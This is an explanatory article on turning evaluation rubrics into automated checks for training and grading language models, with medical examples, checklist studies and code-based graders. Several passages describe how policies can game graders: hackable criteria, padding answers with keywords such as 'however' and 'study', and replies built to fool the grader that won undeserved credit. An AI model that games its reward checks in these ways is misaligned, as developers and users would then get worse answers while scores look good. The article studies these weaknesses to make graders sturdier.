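# Converting fuzzy evaluation rubrics into executable checks for training and oversight

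## What does it mean to turn a rubric into an executable check?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for judging a piece of work. *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of the field by Liu, Jin and colleagues, traces the idea to education, where teachers use a rubric as a scoring guide that lists the aspects of an answer to assess and describes stronger and weaker work on each. Researchers now write rubrics for the output of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Each criterion states one thing the output should or should not do.

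An executable check is any procedure that returns a verdict on a criterion without a person taking part. A code check uses a deterministic program, while a model-judged check uses a language model that reads the criterion and the output. The grader is the program or model that applies the checks. Many papers call it a "verifier" or "judge" instead.

Suppose a patient tells a medical chatbot that she has strep throat and a penicillin allergy, and asks which antibiotic she could take. A doctor who reads the reply can usually tell quickly whether it is safe. To turn that judgment into an executable check, someone has to write down what the doctor looked for, then build a procedure that checks for it in every later reply without a doctor.

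### How training uses a score

So many verdicts are needed mainly because of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer. A grader gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. When the grader uses a rubric, the reward is usually a weighted sum of the grader's verdicts.

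Much of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each answer with the prediction. GRPO does without the second model. It samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes towards it or away from it:

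advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the allergic patient, and the grader gives them rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely.

Advantages depend only on how rewards differ within the group. Rewards of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 produce exactly the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards much further apart, so a grader that barely separates the replies pushes the policy as hard as one that separates them widely. If all four replies get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with questions that are far too easy or far too hard for the policy. It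 also happens when a grader gives every reply 8 out of 10.

### Where a program can decide, and where it cannot

GRPO works with any source of rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, replaced the reward model with a program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program gives a fixed reward if the answer passes its check and zero otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems. For these, the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a minimum length. After training, the smallest model's score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 84.3%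 to 87.6%.

Code suits RLVR for much the same reason as mathematics. A program can run the solution against a set of tests, so nobody has to read it to find out whether it works.

Advice and prose have nothing comparable. One good reply to the allergic patient might suggest azithromycin and warn of side effects, while another might suggest clindamycin and first ask how severe her last reaction was. No reference text matches both. Liu and colleagues list writing, dialogue, planning and style control as typical tasks without a single correct answer.

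A rubric replaces the missing test with many small ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLVR is a special case, a rubric with one criterion. The paper's medical training set has 20,166 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives credit for recommending about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) and for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A program could come close to checking the dose once someone had decided which doses count as "about 150 mEq", but checking the explanation would be much harder.

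### Why people convert

The plainest reason to automate the checks is the number of verdicts that training requires. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 12,519 medical prompts, with five passes over the data and 16 answers per prompt on each pass, or about a million answers in total. Their rubrics averaged 26 criteria in a sample of 500 prompts, so one training run would need about 26 million verdicts. A doctor working full time and giving one verdict every ten seconds would need about 36 years.

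A program also returns the same verdict on the same answer every time, while two doctors may disagree, and one doctor may judge the same answer differently on different days. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count interpretability and control among the main motives for using rubrics. A developer can trace a low reward to the criterion that failed and rewrite that criterion, which a single opaque score does not allow.

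The remaining reason is that explicit criteria may train better models. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric-based rewards with rewards from a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. However, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and the test, so part of the gain may be a fit to that one grader. The best method also had the grader give a single overall score with the rubric in view, so the experiment supports writing the criteria down more strongly than it supports collecting a separate verdict on each.

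### Degrees of hardness

Checks differ in how much interpretation they require at the time of grading, and a "harder" check requires less. The table shows checks at six degrees of hardness for the reply to the allergic patient.

| Degree | Form of the check | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic opinion | "Rate this reply from 1 to 10." | The overall impression of a person or a model |
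| Written criterion | "The reply takes the allergy into account." | A reader's interpretation of that sentence |
| Yes/no question put to a model | "Does the reply avoid recommending any drug of the penicillin class?" | A model's reading of the reply |
| Extracted value | A model lists the drugs that the reply recommends; a program looks each one up in a table of penicillins. | A model for the list, a program for the comparison |
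| Pure code | A program searches the reply for "amoxicillin", "ampicillin" and similar names. | A program |
| Formal specification | "For every prescribed drug *d* and every recorded allergy *a*, *d* does not belong to class *a*." | A proof tool or rule checker that works on structured records |

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes three types of rubric within the softer half of this scale. Holistic rubrics give one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a minimal yes/no statement.

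Much of the work of making a rubric checkable is in the wording, before anyone writes a program. For example, "takes the allergy into account" doesn't specify whether a passing mention is enough. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes instructions for a model that writes medical rubrics, which require every item to have a yes or no answer and to name actual values from the patient's record. An item should check whether the response gives the patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL, not just whether it mentions creatinine. For decisions that affect safety, the instructions also call for an item that checks that the response doesn't make a dangerous recommendation.

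In extraction, the model reads the reply and lists the drugs it recommends, and a program compares that list with a table of penicillins. Anyone can inspect the comparison. If the reply recommends Augmentin, a brand-name drug that contains amoxicillin, the check will detect it only if the model lists it and the table includes it.

A check written only in code can't call a model to interpret the reply. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) sketches a rule for this case. If the question mentions a penicillin allergy, the rule rewards alternatives and deducts points for recommending amoxicillin without a caveat. The caveat is the difficult part, because a plain search for "amoxicillin" fails a good reply such as "Amoxicillin is the usual treatment, but with your allergy you should ask about azithromycin."

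A formal specification gives every term a fixed meaning in logic. A tool can then check each prescription against the specification, or prove that a prescribing program never violates it. But the patient's chatbot writes free text, which a person or program must first convert into a structured record, and that conversion again requires interpretation.

How far a criterion can move along this scale depends on what it requires. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) sorts medical criteria by whether a reference source alone could settle them. For example, a source is enough to check whether an answer gives autoimmune destruction of insulin-producing cells as the cause of type 1 diabetes. The criterion that an answer should "discuss the role of insulin in glucose metabolism" also requires someone to decide how much discussion is enough. Criteria like this can become yes/no questions for a model, but converting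 them to code usually means checking something else, such as whether certain words appear.

### Two translations, two kinds of error

People first write down what they want as a rubric. Then they, or a model working for them, turn the rubric into checks that produce a verdict, and either step can go wrong.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe the same two steps for AI evaluation in general, using terms from the social sciences. "Systematization" means narrowing a broad idea into an explicit definition, and "operationalization" means building the instruments that measure it. They want the steps kept separate partly because different people can contribute to each. Doctors and patients, for example, should be able to dispute a definition of "safe" without reading any code.

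Suppose a criterion forbids recommending a drug of the penicillin class. A reply that recommends cefalexin satisfies it, even though cefalexin is chemically related to penicillin and doctors generally avoid it for patients who have had a severe, immediate reaction to penicillin. The grader is right to pass this reply, because the gap is in the rubric. A reply that recommends Augmentin, which contains a penicillin, violates the criterion, so if it passes because the program's table lacks that name, the error is in the check.

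A better grader fixes only the second problem. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a strong grader, and three frontier models compared its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a check accepts and rejects the same outputs as the criterion it came from. It concerns only the step from rubric to check, so a perfectly faithful check can still enforce a bad criterion. A false positive is a check passing an output that fails the criterion, like the Augmentin reply. A false negative is a check failing an output that meets the criterion, like the reply that mentions amoxicillin only to rule it out.

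Even in mathematics, a check can mark a correct answer wrong. *Tulu 3* reports that models often solved competition problems but did not write the answer in the expected format. Looking for the final answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised the measured score by up to 10 points.

Model graders produce both false positives and false negatives, in very different proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders' verdicts on medical answers with the majority vote of the three frontier models, which is a stronger standard than any of the graders but still not a panel of doctors. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 4.8% of verdicts were false positives and 3.2% were false negatives. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini had 10.3% and 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, had only 1.0% false negatives but 37.1% false positives. A low false-negative rate alone doesn't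 show that a grader is accurate, because a grader that passed everything would have no false negatives.

In GRPO, a wrong verdict on one answer also changes the advantages of the others. The four replies in the earlier example had rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the last one recommends Augmentin, the allergy criterion is worth 0.7 of the reward, and the check misses the brand name, that reply's reward rises to 0.9. The advantages become about +0.65, −0.39, −1.43 and +1.17. Training now pushes hardest towards the dangerous reply and pushes away from the second reply, which the grader scored correctly and which would otherwise have been reinforced.

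## How is a vague quality broken into yes/no questions?

Someone who rates a reply from 1 to 10 has to decide what a good reply needs, compare the reply with that standard, and weigh the results to reach a single number. A checklist evaluator separates these steps. A person or a model reads the task and writes yes/no questions about the reply. A model then reads the reply and answers the questions, and the score is the share of yes answers.

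*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark built this way. One of its instructions is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, half of them positive, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. The checklist has eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether each is one sentence long and whether the summary captures the key points. Small deviations count as failures, so if even one review has two sentences, the answer to the length question is "no". A response with only that flaw scores 7/8, or 0.875.

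Qin and colleagues score the whole benchmark by dividing the total number of yes answers by the total number of questions, so instructions with longer checklists count for more. If a model gets 3 out of 3 on one instruction and 4 out of 8 on another, its score is 7/11, or 0.64. Averaging the two instructions' scores would give 0.75.

People agreed more when they used the yes/no questions. Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then with the checklists. Their agreement on which of two responses was better was 0.284 with the ratings and 0.532 with the checklists, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the gain may come from the order, since the experts had already read every response once before they used the checklists.

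A yes/no question can still be vague. Another instruction in *InFoBench* is to make a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and one of the three checklist questions for it is whether the questionnaire is helpful for that purpose. Qin and colleagues point out that people struggle to agree on what "helpful" means. The checklist separates this question from the easier ones but doesn't make it any more precise.

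### Letting a model do the work

Experts wrote the 2,250 questions in *InFoBench* by hand, but GPT-4 could answer them. Its answers matched the experts' majority vote 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. Answering the questions for 50 instructions cost $19.40 with GPT-4 and $1,416 with experts.

TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced later in 2024, also has a model write the checklist. The model sees only the instruction and writes all the questions in one step, so a new task needs no expert. In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) reran the method with newer models on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. The better response got the higher score in 75 pairs and the lower score in 10. The other 15 pairs tied. Ties are hard to avoid with short checklists because five equally weighted questions allow only six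 different scores.

A model can also start from a named quality instead of an instruction. Experts define a dimension such as fluency, and the model turns the definition into specific questions that apply to every text. Zhou and Tan tried this on 100 summaries, and the share of yes answers had a rank correlation of 0.82 with experts' fluency ratings.

When a task has a correct answer, the checklist questions can include it. *MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests web search with tasks such as reporting the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. One of the 14 checklist items requires the report to name *The Brutalist* as the winner for best drama, so the model grading the report needs no other information about the awards. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, a program looks up the current value and inserts it into the checklist before grading.

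A reference answer also provides a simple way to test the questions. For *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models draft checklists from problems and their reference answers, revised the checklists by hand, and then applied each one to its reference answer. They deleted the 1.1% of items that the reference answers failed. Experts with doctorates later judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 items appropriate. Checking against the reference answer catches items that are too strict or wrong, but it misses items that every answer would pass.

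### HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025), which involved 262 physicians, is the best-known rubric written by experts. Most of its criteria each apply to only one conversation, and every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

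The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth +7, +5 and −8. An answer that meets the first and also makes the penalized mistake scores (7 − 8)/12, or about −8%. An answer that says nothing relevant scores zero, so under this rule a harmful answer can score lower than an empty one, which can't happen when the score is simply the share of yes answers.

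Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, a difference that a single overall rating would not have shown. They seem to have scored low on completeness partly because they are short.

To find out whether a model could stand in for the physicians, OpenAI collected 60,896 of their verdicts on individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing criteria that are met and criteria that are not (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have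 a macro-F1 of about 0.44. On a sample of 3,000 cases, Agnoli and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another.

The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would. That is a modest standard, since physicians judging the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time. The verdicts also cover only 34 general "consensus" criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations, so they don't show how well GPT-4.1 handles the thousands of specific criteria like the one about warfarin.

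### When checklists helped and when they hurt

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested generated checklists more systematically. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways: with a basic prompt, with TICK's prompt, with an instruction to consider the expected answer, at half the basic length, at 1.5 times the basic length, and with a round of self-revision. Eight models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, then evaluated responses in two tasks, picking the better of two responses and rating a single response from 1 to 5.

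The evaluators judged each case ten times without a checklist. In the selective condition, they got a checklist only for cases where their ten verdicts differed enough. The idea was that a checklist might help with hard cases and only distract on easy ones.

For picking the better response, using checklists selectively led to a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of evaluator and checklist type. GPT-4o and one small Gemma model improved with all six types, while four of the eight evaluators improved with none. Still, six of the eight did worst with no checklist.

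For 1-to-5 ratings, using checklists selectively brought no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations. Every evaluator did better with at least one kind of checklist than with none, and worse with at least one other. No way of writing the questions was consistently best. GPT-4o did best with questions that took the expected answer into account, and three of the other models did best with self-revised questions.

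Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had moved the smallest evaluator's scores away from people's scores, and removed one item at a time to find which were responsible. About 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that agreement improved without them, though usually only slightly. The researchers then read the most harmful items. About 10% of these covered too little of what mattered in the response, but more than 85% looked like reasonable questions, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

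One task was to rewrite a request for a day off in a more professional tone. Two of the questions were whether the email kept a professional tone throughout and whether its subject line was appropriate. Both counted as helpful in the checklist from the basic prompt but as harmful, with identical wording, in the checklist from TICK's prompt. The wording of those questions alone therefore can't explain the harm. The cause may have been the other items on the list or noise in a small model's ratings.

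Other items were more obviously flawed because they required more than the task did. One task only required naming the programming language of a short piece of code, but its checklist included whether the response identified the `printf` function as characteristic of C. People gave the response 5 out of 5, and so did the evaluator until it saw the checklist and lowered its rating. A response that just said "C" would be completely correct and still fail that item.

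Two features of the study's design limit what its negative results show. First, the evaluators answered the questions and then gave an overall verdict, so the study tested whether checklists help evaluators judge, not whether the share of yes answers works as a score. Second, the human ratings in the 1-to-5 task came from *InFoBench*, where the experts' agreement had been only 0.284. A checklist could be sound and still fail to predict ratings that the raters didn't agree on. Furuhashi and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and most of the "harmful" items look reasonable, which supports it.

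### Common defects in criteria

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, catalogue what goes wrong in the writing. They had experts criticize 85 rubrics and sorted the complaints into nine defects. Four of them appear together in this criterion for the patient with strep throat and a penicillin allergy:

"The reply is clear and medically accurate, and recommends azithromycin in its first sentence."

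| Defect | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled conditions | A reply that names azithromycin in its second sentence fails, just like one that recommends amoxicillin. | Split the criterion into three and score each separately. |
| Subjective wording | Graders have different ideas of "clear". | "The reply explains every medical abbreviation it uses." |
| Correctness without a reference | The grader has to know which drugs are safe. | "The reply recommends no drug on the attached list of penicillins." |
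| Needless rigidity | A good reply that suggests clindamycin fails. | "The reply recommends at least one drug on the attached list of alternatives." |

A repair that fixes one problem can create another. Adding a reference makes a criterion easier to check, but also makes it too rigid if the reference is only one of several good answers. *MARCA* can safely name *The Brutalist* because it was the only film to win the award. Azithromycin is one of several suitable drugs, so the repaired criterion needs a list. The repair for "clear" also has a drawback, because a reply can explain all its abbreviations and still be confusing.

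The other five defects include leaving out something the task requires, scoring the same thing twice and grading the wrong objective. A "hackable" criterion rewards something easy to inflate, such as listing at least ten advantages, whether or not they are relevant. The last defect is badly weighted points. In one example, the rubric for a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a project gives 5 points for the correct filename and 1 for the right recommendation.

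Aich and colleagues then planted the defects in 60 sound rubrics written by experts, producing 720 damaged versions. They didn't grade any answers with them. Instead, they computed 17 measures from the rubrics themselves, many of which relied on GPT-5.5 playing a panel of five experts. For one measure, each simulated expert voted on whether a criterion was essential to the task:

content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

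Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. When half of a rubric's criteria became hackable, its average ratio fell by 2.83 standard deviations, and needless rigidity lowered it by 2.04. Bundling misleadingly raised one measure of relevance by 1.50 standard deviations, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. Selecting rubrics by average relevance would therefore favour bundled criteria.

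Subjective wording and missing references barely changed the measures. For missing references, no measure moved by more than 0.32 standard deviations. Asking a model to find the defects also worked poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right defect, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases, but it didn't identify the missing references in any of the 60 rubrics that had them, and it wrongly reported defects in most of the sound rubrics.

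The results on points come closest to showing an effect on grades. In the original rubrics, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the fewest points would still keep 95% of the score on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. However, the simulated panel decided which criteria were essential, so these figures show differences between the experts' point values and a model's judgments.

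HealthBench offers better evidence of how missing references affect actual grades. One of its general criteria is that an answer contains no factually incorrect information, which leaves the grader to find any errors unaided. Agnoli and colleagues found that 93.4% of the AI Overviews graded on this criterion passed. For many questions, physicians had also described a specific false or harmful claim to look for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. GPT-4.1 graded both kinds of criteria, and it found at least one of these named errors in 28% of the Overviews that it passed on the general one. Unless it flagged named errors that weren't there, it missed mistakes that it could recognize once someone had described them.

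Subjective wording seems to matter less, at least among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more on criteria with more evaluative language, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing in the conversation mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with either problem, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Disagreement was hardly higher, at 13.4%, where medicine has no settled answer. If a patient never says how severe her last allergic reaction was, two doctors may judge the same reply differently, however carefully the criterion is worded.

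## How is a written criterion turned into code?

A model usually still has to read every reply to answer a yes/no question about it. A program can check replies without that step, but it can't judge whether an argument is convincing. Converting a criterion to code therefore means finding something a program can detect that reliably correlates with the quality the criterion describes.

### Instructions that are already checkable

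Some instructions already name something observable. In 2023, Google researchers released IFEval, a test built from 25 kinds of such instructions, including minimum lengths, required keywords and a ban on commas. A short program checks each kind.

Even these programs give wrong results. If a user wants a reply that begins with a certain phrase and the model first writes "Sure, here it is:", a strict program fails the reply. IFEval therefore also reports a looser score. The program checks the reply again with the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text removed, and passes it if any version meets the instruction. This fixes the false negative but allows false positives, such as passing a reply that is one line over a length limit.

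Writing a program for every new instruction takes time, so AutoIF, a 2024 method from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, has a model do it. The model starts from a few dozen handwritten instructions and invents more. For each one, it writes several checking programs and several test replies labeled by whether they follow the instruction. AutoIF keeps only the programs that get most of the test replies right, and only the test replies that most programs get right. The model then describes in words what each program checks, and AutoIF discards the instruction if the description contradicts the instruction. These filters catch bugs and occasional misreadings, but they are weaker against a misreading that the model makes every time, because the same model writes the programs and the tests.

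VerIF, a 2025 method from Tsinghua University, uses code to check only some requirements. Programs check length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model judges style and content. The reward combines both results.

IFBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, tested what training on such constraints does to a model. Many models with high IFEval scores had learned the familiar kinds of instruction but did much worse on IFBench's 58 new constraints. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of constraints helped, but it made the answers themselves worse. A model grader that judged only how well the replies did the underlying task tended to prefer replies from before the training.

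A program can check a criterion correctly and still leave the quality of the writing unmeasured. If a cover letter earns its whole reward for using the word "harbour" three times, a poor letter that does so earns as much as a good one. In the IFBench paper, training with this kind of reward lowered the quality of responses, and adding a score from a general reward model recovered some of it.

### Compiling a rubric into a program

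Dhole and colleagues tried to write code for qualities that are much harder to observe, such as accuracy, cogency and emotional appeal. A frontier model reads a one-sentence definition of each criterion and writes a Python function that takes a question and an answer and returns points. The model does this once, and no model is used for scoring after that. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

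Code can express rules that a list of weighted items can't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function that scores the completeness of medical answers differently depending on the request. If the user asks for something brief, an answer needs ten words to get all three points for substance, and otherwise it needs 80. Its function for accuracy adds four points if the answer properly refuses a harmful request and deducts four if the answer gives usable instructions.

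The functions mostly look for words that tend to accompany a quality. GPT-5.5 wrote this one for cogency, which is roughly whether an argument's premises support its conclusion:

| What the function looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 40 words | +1 |
| A sign of a conclusion, such as "therefore", "so" or "should" | +2, or −2 if there is none |
| Two signs of a premise, such as "because" or "evidence" | +2, or −1.5 if there are none |
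| Two linking expressions, such as "thus" or "leads to" | +2 |
| A sign of evidence, such as "study" or "percent" | +1 |
| A sign of an objection, such as "however" or "but" | +1 |
| At least 35% of the main words in the question | +1, or −2 if there are fewer |
| "Because" twice in quick succession, in a repetitive text | −2 |

The function does not analyze the argument. It also matches strings of letters instead of whole words, so "also" and "person" count as signs of a conclusion because they contain "so".

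A more serious fault is that Claude's function for medical accuracy can score dangerous advice above safe advice. It gives three points for consistency if the answer contains no pair of opposites, such as "safe" and "dangerous", and deducts a point if it contains two or more pairs. The list of opposites includes "should" and "should not", and "recommended" and "not recommended". A reply that tells the patient with a penicillin allergy, "Amoxicillin is not recommended for you, and you should not take it," therefore loses a point because it contains both of these pairs, while "Take amoxicillin three times a day" gains three because it contains no pairs. Another of Claude's functions gives any reply that contains the letters "allerg" full marks for dealing with the patient's allergy.

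### How well the programs judged

Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The pairs came from HealthBench (medical questions), ArgQuality (arguments) and HelpSteer (chatbot replies rated for helpfulness). A program was right if it gave the better answer a higher score, and ties counted as errors. Three models each wrote three versions of the code for each dataset, one in plain Python and two with language-processing tools.

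| Method | HealthBench (255 pairs) | ArgQuality (94 pairs) | HelpSteer (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with the written criteria | .52 | .76 | .62 |
| Average of the nine programs | .48 | .80 | .66 |
| Best of the nine programs | .53 | .91 | .75 |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | .64 | .90 | .79 |

On the medical questions, even the best program did no better than a random choice, given a sampling error of about .03 with 255 pairs. The program with the "should not" fault scored .42. The criteria were only five general definitions, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of the physicians' specific items. Code might handle a specific item better, such as one about doubling a dose of warfarin, because it gives the code something definite to look for, but this wasn't tested.

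The result for arguments looks much better, partly because the comparison favours the code. The code was compared with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model that wrongly passed so many criteria in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. The model had to answer yes or no to each criterion, which produced eight ties among the 94 pairs, all counted as errors. When it rated each criterion from 1 to 10 instead, its accuracy rose from .76 to .81. The same change raised the smaller Qwen3-14B from .65 to .90, almost matching the best program. Much of the code's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing its finer scores with yes-or-no answers.

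Reporting the best of nine versions also overstates how well the code performs, since nobody could have known beforehand which version would score highest. The best version was different on each dataset, and the combination of model and tools that did best on arguments was the one that scored .42 on medical questions. The average scores are a better guide to what a new user should expect. They are slightly above the written criteria's scores on two datasets and below them on the third.

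The gain in speed is clearer. The fastest programs took 0.0088 seconds per comparison, while Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.688 seconds, 192 times as long. Run one after another, half a million comparisons would take 73 minutes instead of almost ten days. Programs that call language tools are slower, and the kind that did best on arguments was only about 13 times as fast as the model.

A good model grader is already fairly consistent, so the perfect repeatability of code adds only a limited benefit. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Code removes the remaining variation, but any error in it will recur on every run.

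Dhole and colleagues didn't train a model against the programs, and they warn that doing so could encourage gaming. For example, a policy could easily raise its score on the cogency function by adding "however" and "study" to its answers without arguing any better.

### Extracting a value and comparing it

Many of these faults arise because the program has to find the relevant part of a free-text answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find that part and a program to do the comparison. Its method, RLR³, trains models that answer questions about images.

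Suppose a question shows a railway timetable and asks when the last train leaves. The rubric contains the criterion "gives the departure time". It stores the target, 18:15, separately, along with the name of a function that compares times. A language model, called the extractor, reads the question, the reply and the criterion. It finds "6:15 pm" in the reply and passes it to the function, which treats the two times as equal. Other functions compare text, mathematical expressions, lists, and boxes or points in an image. The function for expressions accepts 2/3 when the target is 4/6.

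The extractor receives neither the target ("18:15") nor the image (the timetable). If it had the target, it might copy the time from there instead of from the reply. It might also use the timetable to work out the answer itself, which would give credit to a reply that never stated one.

Some criteria, such as whether a description means the same as a reference text, have no value to extract. For these, the same model judges the response and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train this grader, 61% of the criteria went to a comparison function. The questions were mostly about mathematics, charts and other images with definite answers, so the share would probably be much lower for advice or prose.

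Almost any criterion can look extractable if the extracted value can be "true". Suppose a criterion requires a reply to correctly describe a man as wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. A model could read the reply and return "true", and a program could then confirm that "true" equals "true", but the model would have made the whole judgment. Yu and colleagues therefore forbid this when the rubric is written. The program may check a value that the reply contains, but not the model's opinion of the reply.

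The same model was trained on three open datasets, once with RLVR and once with RLR³, and its scores were averaged across 15 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 73.5.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Most of the improvement came from RLVR, and RLR³ added 0.8 to 1.7 points. Each run's reported scores come from the checkpoint that did best on these same 15 benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably a little too high. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of extraction, because RLR³ gave credit for more than the final answer and combined the scores differently.

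A separate audit of the grader gives better evidence about extraction. Yu and colleagues collected 1,000 ordinary replies, made 1,000 defective ones (250 of each kind in the table), and measured how often the grader gave undeserved credit.

| Kind of defective reply | Extraction, target and image hidden | Extraction, nothing hidden | No comparison program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
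| Off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Extraction was better than leaving the verdict to the model only when the target was hidden from the extractor. All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary replies, so a test without defective replies would have missed the difference.

One of the defective replies answered a question about which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. It described a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. A model acting as judge gave it full credit because the description fitted. The extractor found no name, so the program gave it zero.

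Even with extraction, deceptive replies received nearly a fifth of the undeserved credit they were designed to get. A reply can mention the right answer in its reasoning but give a different final answer, or none. If the extractor picks out the right answer, the program correctly matches it to the target but passes a reply that should fail.

### Rewording a criterion until code can check it

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) changed the criteria that code couldn't check. Its benchmark has 100 office tasks, such as formatting a paper or calculating a payroll, which took people an average of 2.3 hours each. The output is a file, which makes some checks easier than in free text. A Word document, for example, stores its line spacing as a number.

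A model drafts a rubric for each task, and experts revise it and delete items that are vague or impossible to verify. A coding agent then writes a program for the rubric and checks it for mismatches with the rubric. Experts review the code item by item. Where an item is still too subjective, they reword it in more concrete, observable terms, and the agent rewrites the code.

Next, experts grade files that AI agents have produced and compare their verdicts with the program's on every item. What they do about a disagreement depends on its cause:

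| Cause of the disagreement | Repair |
|---|---|
| A bug in the program | Correct the code |
| An ambiguous item | Revise the rubric |
| Experts who read the item differently | Agree on one standard |
| A valid solution that the program doesn't recognize | Extend the code to accept it |

The team repeats this until the verdicts are "sufficiently aligned". The finished benchmark has 2,228 items, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the experts and the code agree.

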